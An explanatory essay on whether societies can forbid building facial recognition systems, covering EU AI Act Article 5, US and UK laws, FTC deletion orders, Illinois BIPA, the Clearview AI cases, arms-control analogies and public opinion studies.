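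Some philosophers would object to the tool even if the company were certain never to release it. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel whenever he liked. On this view, people whose obscurity depends on Meta's good behaviour have already lost something, because they now have it only by Meta's permission. The argument may be too broad, since it would also apply if Meta had the engineers and photographs to build a face search but had not built one. Still, building the tool makes a difference, because an executive could then use it the same day instead of waiting a year for it to be developed.

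General-purpose models complicate the comparison, because refusing to build face recognition would apparently mean refusing to build the whole model. Developers can instead remove names from captions or hide faces before training. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang et al., 2022) blurred the faces in a well-known collection of pictures and found that networks trained on the blurred version recognised objects almost as accurately as before. A general-purpose model trained this way would have little face-recognition ability for its developer to withhold. But it would also be worse at telling a blind man that his daughter is smiling, so removing the names while leaving the faces may be the better compromise.

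A developer that leaves a model able to recognize faces but trains it to refuse has to justify that choice by the model's other uses. Reading labels, explaining diagrams and describing rooms can be good justification. A finished face search on a company's server has no other purpose, so it can't be justified this way. The company would have to delete it to return to the position of never having built one. Facebook went only part of the way when it deleted a billion face templates in 2021, because it kept the photographs and the matching software and could have computed the templates again.

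## Can a society forbid building, and who should decide?

Most of the facial recognition laws that campaigners and journalists call bans forbid some uses but leave companies free to develop the software, and often to sell it. To find out whether a law forbids building, we have to check which actions it prohibits.

### The verbs of Article 5

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known prohibitions. Article 5 lists practices that legislators considered incompatible with fundamental rights, four of which mainly concern faces. For three of these, it forbids "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "use". A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, even for free. Putting a system into service means supplying it to its first user, or starting to use a system one has built. For the fourth practice, live identification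 by the police, Article 5 forbids only use.

| Practice | May a company develop the system? | May it sell the system in the EU? | May anyone use it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database | Yes | No | No |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Yes | Only for medical or safety reasons | Only for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from someone's body | Yes | No | No, except to label or filter lawfully acquired data |
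| Live identification by police in public places | Yes | Yes | Only for three purposes, with permission |

According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a company may sell live identification systems to European police if it follows the Act's rules for high-risk products. The police may use them only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A watchlist of everyone wanted for any offence would not qualify. Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, though in an emergency officers may start first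 and apply within 24 hours.

The clause on scraping comes closest to forbidding building. A company that runs a scraper is using one AI system to build a database for another, so a ban on using the scraper also bans building the database. The Commission's example of a forbidden practice closely resembles Clearview AI's, including the list of websites.

But the clause does not cover a database that was finished before February 2025 and has not been expanded since, although data protection law still applies. The Commission also regards a service that takes one person's picture and searches the web for matches as targeted scraping, which the clause allows. PimEyes could hardly rely on that if it collects faces before a customer requests a search.

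Training data is a borderline case. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, tells companies that they may not scrape faces indiscriminately to train facial recognition. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they may if the collection is used only to train or test a model and does not identify the people in it. Yet they also say that the ban covers any collection that can be used for facial recognition, whatever its main purpose. A training set that groups photographs by person seems to fit both descriptions, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which one applies.

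### Angry customers and angry employees

Under the clause on emotions, a call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but it may do so with its customers' voices. A supermarket may also use cameras to look for a customer who seems about to commit a robbery. A broadcaster may count how often a television presenter smiles, because a smile is only an expression, but it may not use software to conclude that an employee is happy. The ban also protects job applicants.

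The Act's preamble justifies this clause partly by the limited reliability of emotion inference, but that reason applies equally to customers. The distinction between customers and staff or students makes more sense as protection against the power of employers and schools. Under the clause, a vendor may develop an anger detector and sell it for use on customers. An employer who used it on staff would break the law, whether or not the vendor's contract forbade that use.

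The clause on categories is also narrower than it sounds. It covers software intended to deduce a person's race or religion, but not software that sorts people by skin colour, and its list omits gender and personality. A separate clause forbids using only a person's traits or profile to predict that they will commit a crime. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police who make such a prediction from facial features alone.

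### Doctors, researchers and soldiers

The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. An employer may offer an autistic employee a certified medical device that labels expressions, but may not monitor staff for stress or burnout. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. Pain and tiredness are physical states rather than emotions under the Act, so the ban does not cover software like PainChek or cameras that detect drowsy drivers.

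The research exemption matters more to the question of whether a society can forbid building in advance. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release. A European laboratory could therefore develop software to tell ethnic groups apart, like the software in the 2018 paper on Uyghur faces, without breaching Article 5. Data protection law might still stop it from using the photographs. The exemption ends when researchers test a system in real conditions. A town that wants to try live recognition on volunteers at a carnival has to follow the Act's rules, including its special rules for such trials.

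Systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes are exempt too. If a company also sells such a system to the police, the Act applies to it, but an intelligence agency may still use it for national security without complying. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. An agency looking for a terrorist could run live recognition on a street where the police would need a judge's permission. The prohibitions also concern the European market, so a European company may build most of these systems for customers elsewhere.

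Regulators have been able to fine companies for breaching Article 5 since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 2 December 2026 a new prohibition took effect on software that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that makes images of child abuse. Its wording, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, has the same three verbs, so European legislators did not forbid development even of software whose main purpose is abuse.

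### Portland, Washington and London

Portland has banned city agencies from using facial recognition and private companies from using it in places open to the public. Both bans cover only use, so a programmer in a Portland office may still develop the technology.

In September 2026, five Democratic members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the bill would stop federal agencies from using systems that identify people by face, voice or gait, and from spending federal money on them. States and cities would have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain grants, including some for policing. Courts could not admit evidence that agencies collected in breach of the law, and people whose data an agency had used could sue.

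The bill, which has not become law, is another ban on use. It would leave companies free to develop the software and sell it to shops or foreign governments. It would still affect what they build, because a developer with no prospect of federal customers has less reason to invest. Agencies would need Congress's explicit permission for each system (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*), whereas now opponents of a system have to persuade Congress to intervene.

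The British plan of November 2026 would set conditions on facial recognition rather than ban it. The Home Office intends to let police use the technology where they have reason to believe that wanted people could be in the area. If a force broke the rules, the new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop it from using facial recognition. Businesses that use it against crime would get a separate legal code. The government is also helping to expand police use, spending £11 million to triple the number of live recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales.

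### Rules that reach the builder

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy software they had already built. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app, trained facial recognition software on its customers' pictures, and sold the software to businesses. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the models it had developed with those pictures. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2023 the FTC barred the company for five years from using facial recognition for security, and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

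These deletion orders take away what a company gained by misusing people's photographs, which gives other developers a reason to ask permission first. But they punish the way a company got its data and do not forbid the product. Everalbum, which by then called itself Paravision, said it had already released a newer model trained without its customers' pictures. The orders also come late, since a customer may already have a copy of the software.

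Illinois acts earlier, through its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A private company must get a person's written consent before it collects a template of their face, and may never sell the template. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law carelessly and $5,000 if it does so deliberately or recklessly. Suppose a developer copies photographs of a million Americans from the web and computes templates of their faces. About 4 per cent of Americans live in Illinois, so the developer could owe 40,000 people at least $1,000 each, or $40 million in total. It could avoid this only by getting their written consent beforehand, which is impossible when it doesn't know who they are.

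EFF supports laws like this one, and would add a rule against penalising people who refuse consent, for instance by charging them more or making them stand in a longer queue. Without such a rule, a company could make refusing so inconvenient that few people would do it.

The Illinois law has two large gaps. It does not bind the state's own police, and it generally does not apply to conduct outside the state. Illinois residents whose photographs were in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining it. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the companies because the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

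Clearview AI has faced orders to stop collecting and to stop selling. In 2022 regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million and told it to delete its data on people in their countries. The Dutch regulator fined it a further €30.5 million in 2024, Secure Privacy reports. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that European law applies to it. In early 2024 it was still advertising a collection of more than 40 billion pictures. Even a willing company would find it hard to delete its data on everyone in France, because it can't tell from a face where a person lives.

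In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit brought in Illinois by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to deny most private companies in the United States access to its database, and to deny Illinois police access for five years. Although the plaintiffs had Clearview in an American court, they obtained only these limits on access, not the destruction of the database. European regulators had ordered deletion but lacked the power to enforce it. An American regulator with a clear law behind it probably could, so the European failure does not show that such orders can never work.

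### Germs and lasers

Arms control includes both bans on developing weapons and narrower bans on using or transferring them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not mention development. It is a rare example of a ban that states agreed to before the weapons had come into wide use.

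A ban on development is harder to enforce than a ban on use, though it sounds stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and for years after joining, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. A state that could hide all that could also hide a few engineers working on facial recognition. To catch them, inspectors would have to search the computers of ordinary programmers, which critics of surveillance would oppose.

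For matching software, the laser protocol is therefore the better model. The methods are public, copies cost almost nothing, and the same program unlocks phones. But a police force that runs the software on crowds needs cameras, a contract and officers on the street, and eventually has to explain its arrests in court, all of which journalists and judges can notice. A rule against transfer could not stop someone from secretly passing on a copy, but it could stop a company from openly selling a foreign police force the installation, updates and support that make a copy useful. Article 5 has no such rule for exports.

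A database that can name almost anyone is different because it is expensive to assemble and cheap to copy afterwards. Assembling one means collecting pictures from the web for years, which websites can notice. But the finished templates take up surprisingly little space. If each consisted of 2,048 numbers, like those in Meta's unreleased glasses software, and each number took four bytes, 40 billion templates would need

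40 billion × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 330 terabytes

That would fit on fewer than 20 large hard drives. Once the templates exist, a thief or a dishonest employee could take them, and no rule about their use would bring them back. The law has to apply when the templates are collected, so the biological convention's ban on acquiring and keeping is the better model here.

The convention also allows good uses. Scientists can keep dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, provided the type and quantity suit that purpose. A law on facial recognition could similarly let a blind man keep face templates of fifty friends who have agreed to it, while forbidding a company to keep billions of templates of strangers. The same test could rule out software that claims to detect criminals by their faces, since it has no good purpose in any quantity. Someone could still train such a classifier at home, but most of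 the harm would come from selling it to employers and police forces, which is hard to do in secret.

### Asking the people affected

Any such law needs someone to decide which purposes are good. Leslie wants public deliberation led by the communities that the technology affects. A vendor knows what its product can do, but someone the police have repeatedly stopped knows more about what happens after a false match and has no financial interest in selling the product. It is hard to decide who counts as affected, because cameras can scan almost anyone's face.

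The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies data and AI, tried something similar in 2020. Its Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 members of the public, who spent about 60 hours hearing evidence and discussing which uses of biometrics were acceptable. They recommended stronger legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for the design and use of these systems, but did not call for a general ban. Their conclusions deserve more weight than an opinion poll because they had time to question experts and each other. But 50 people cannot represent every minority in a country, and nobody had to follow their advice. The government announced its independent watchdog for the police five years after the council reported, when several forces were already using live recognition.

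Surveys can include far more people. In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues asked 3,745 people what software should be allowed to infer from a portrait. They recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, because such workers have labelled many of the datasets used in computer vision. About half read about a company that used the software to choose advertisements for social media users, and the rest read about one that used it, along with other assessments, to select job applicants. Everyone rated eight inferences from 1 (strongly agree that the inference is acceptable) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 as neutral.

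| Inference | Average rating, advertising | Average rating, hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Assertiveness | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Likability | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| All eight inferences | 3.85 | 4.41 |

People rejected inferences about character for both advertising and hiring. A majority accepted inferences about skin colour, gender and emotional expression for advertising, but not for hiring. People also rated inferences about glasses less favourably for hiring. The objection to inferring skin colour was mild on average, though, since its rating of 4.19 is barely past neutral. Some people rated whether each inference was "fair" and others whether it was "reasonable" or one of four similar words, with or without a definition. The wording made no significant difference, which suggests the answers reflect fairly stable opinions.

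The reasons people gave are more useful than the ratings. Engelmann and colleagues sorted 29,760 written explanations, most of them with a language model that had agreed with human coders 95 per cent of the time in a test. About three-quarters of the objections to inferring character were that software can't tell such things from a face. If that is right, it is a reason not to build the product, because restricting who can buy it wouldn't make the inferences true. People who objected to inferring visible features in hiring mostly objected to that use of the software. About half said the feature was irrelevant to the job, and about a fifth said that using it would do harm.

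Some of the approval rested on weaker reasoning. In 55 per cent of the explanations for accepting inferences about character in hiring, people said that the trait was relevant to the job. Wanting likeable staff doesn't make likability visible in a face. Most people who accepted the other group of inferences, which included emotional expression, thought the software could make them accurately. They were right if they meant that it can recognise a smile, but the evidence on facial expressions is against them if they meant happiness. A person filling in a ten-minute survey probably won't separate these two claims, but a council that has heard from psychologists could.

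*AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) compared how 122 students and researchers who had shown knowledge of AI and 122 laypeople rated the same scenarios. The two groups gave somewhat different reasons, but the study found no effect of competence on their ratings. Groups this small could hide a modest difference, and most of the experts were young people at European universities. Still, the study gives no support to leaving the decision to experts on the grounds that people oppose the technology because they don't understand how AI works.

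The British government's consultation is weaker evidence of what the public wants. The Home Office says it revealed strong support for facial recognition and a need for stronger safeguards. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, so the respondents may not represent the public. It also asked about the legal framework for a technology the police were already using, so someone who favoured stronger safeguards might still have preferred that nobody build it.

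### When the majority approves

Even an accurate measure of public support would not settle the matter, because the benefits and harms fall on different people. Suppose a city of a million people votes on live cameras and, as in the earlier example of a biased system, a tenth of them would account for more than half of the false alerts. If all 100,000 of them vote no and 60 per cent of the others vote yes, the cameras are approved by 540,000 to 460,000, and most of those who voted yes will never be stopped by police over a false match.

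One answer is to give the affected group a veto. But its members may disagree, since some may live where crime is worst and want the cameras. Somebody would also have to decide who speaks for the group. Different affected groups may also want opposite things, so a majority can wrong a minority by banning a system as well as by building one. Blind people, for example, have asked for glasses that recognise their acquaintances, while a woman hiding from a violent former husband has reason to fear anything that helps strangers recognise her.

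A more workable approach is to protect certain interests from any vote and let elected legislators decide the rest after proper deliberation. No majority should be able to authorise a list of peaceful protesters or a search for gay men. Legislators can decide whether police may use a short watchlist to look for violent suspects, provided that the people most likely to be stopped by mistake have a real say in the conditions. Those people might accept the cameras if police needed independent evidence, beyond the alert itself, before making an arrest.

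Courts can enforce the protected rights, but they usually act late because they need a complaint from someone a system has already affected. South Wales Police first scanned Ed Bridges in 2017, and the Court of Appeal did not rule against the force until 2020. The judges objected to the rules rather than the technology, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The government announced a specific law only in November 2026. If a society wants to decide before anyone builds or buys a system, its legislators have to act without waiting for a victim.

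Legislators also have to consider people who cannot vote for them. A country's voters can accept cameras on their own streets, but they cannot consent on behalf of foreigners whose photographs a company has copied from the web, or of dissidents abroad whom another government will track with exported software. These people have the best claim to a say in whether the system is built, but even a fair national debate gives them none. An international ban on transferring the technology would protect some of them, and countries could agree to it without settling whether each may use the technology at home.
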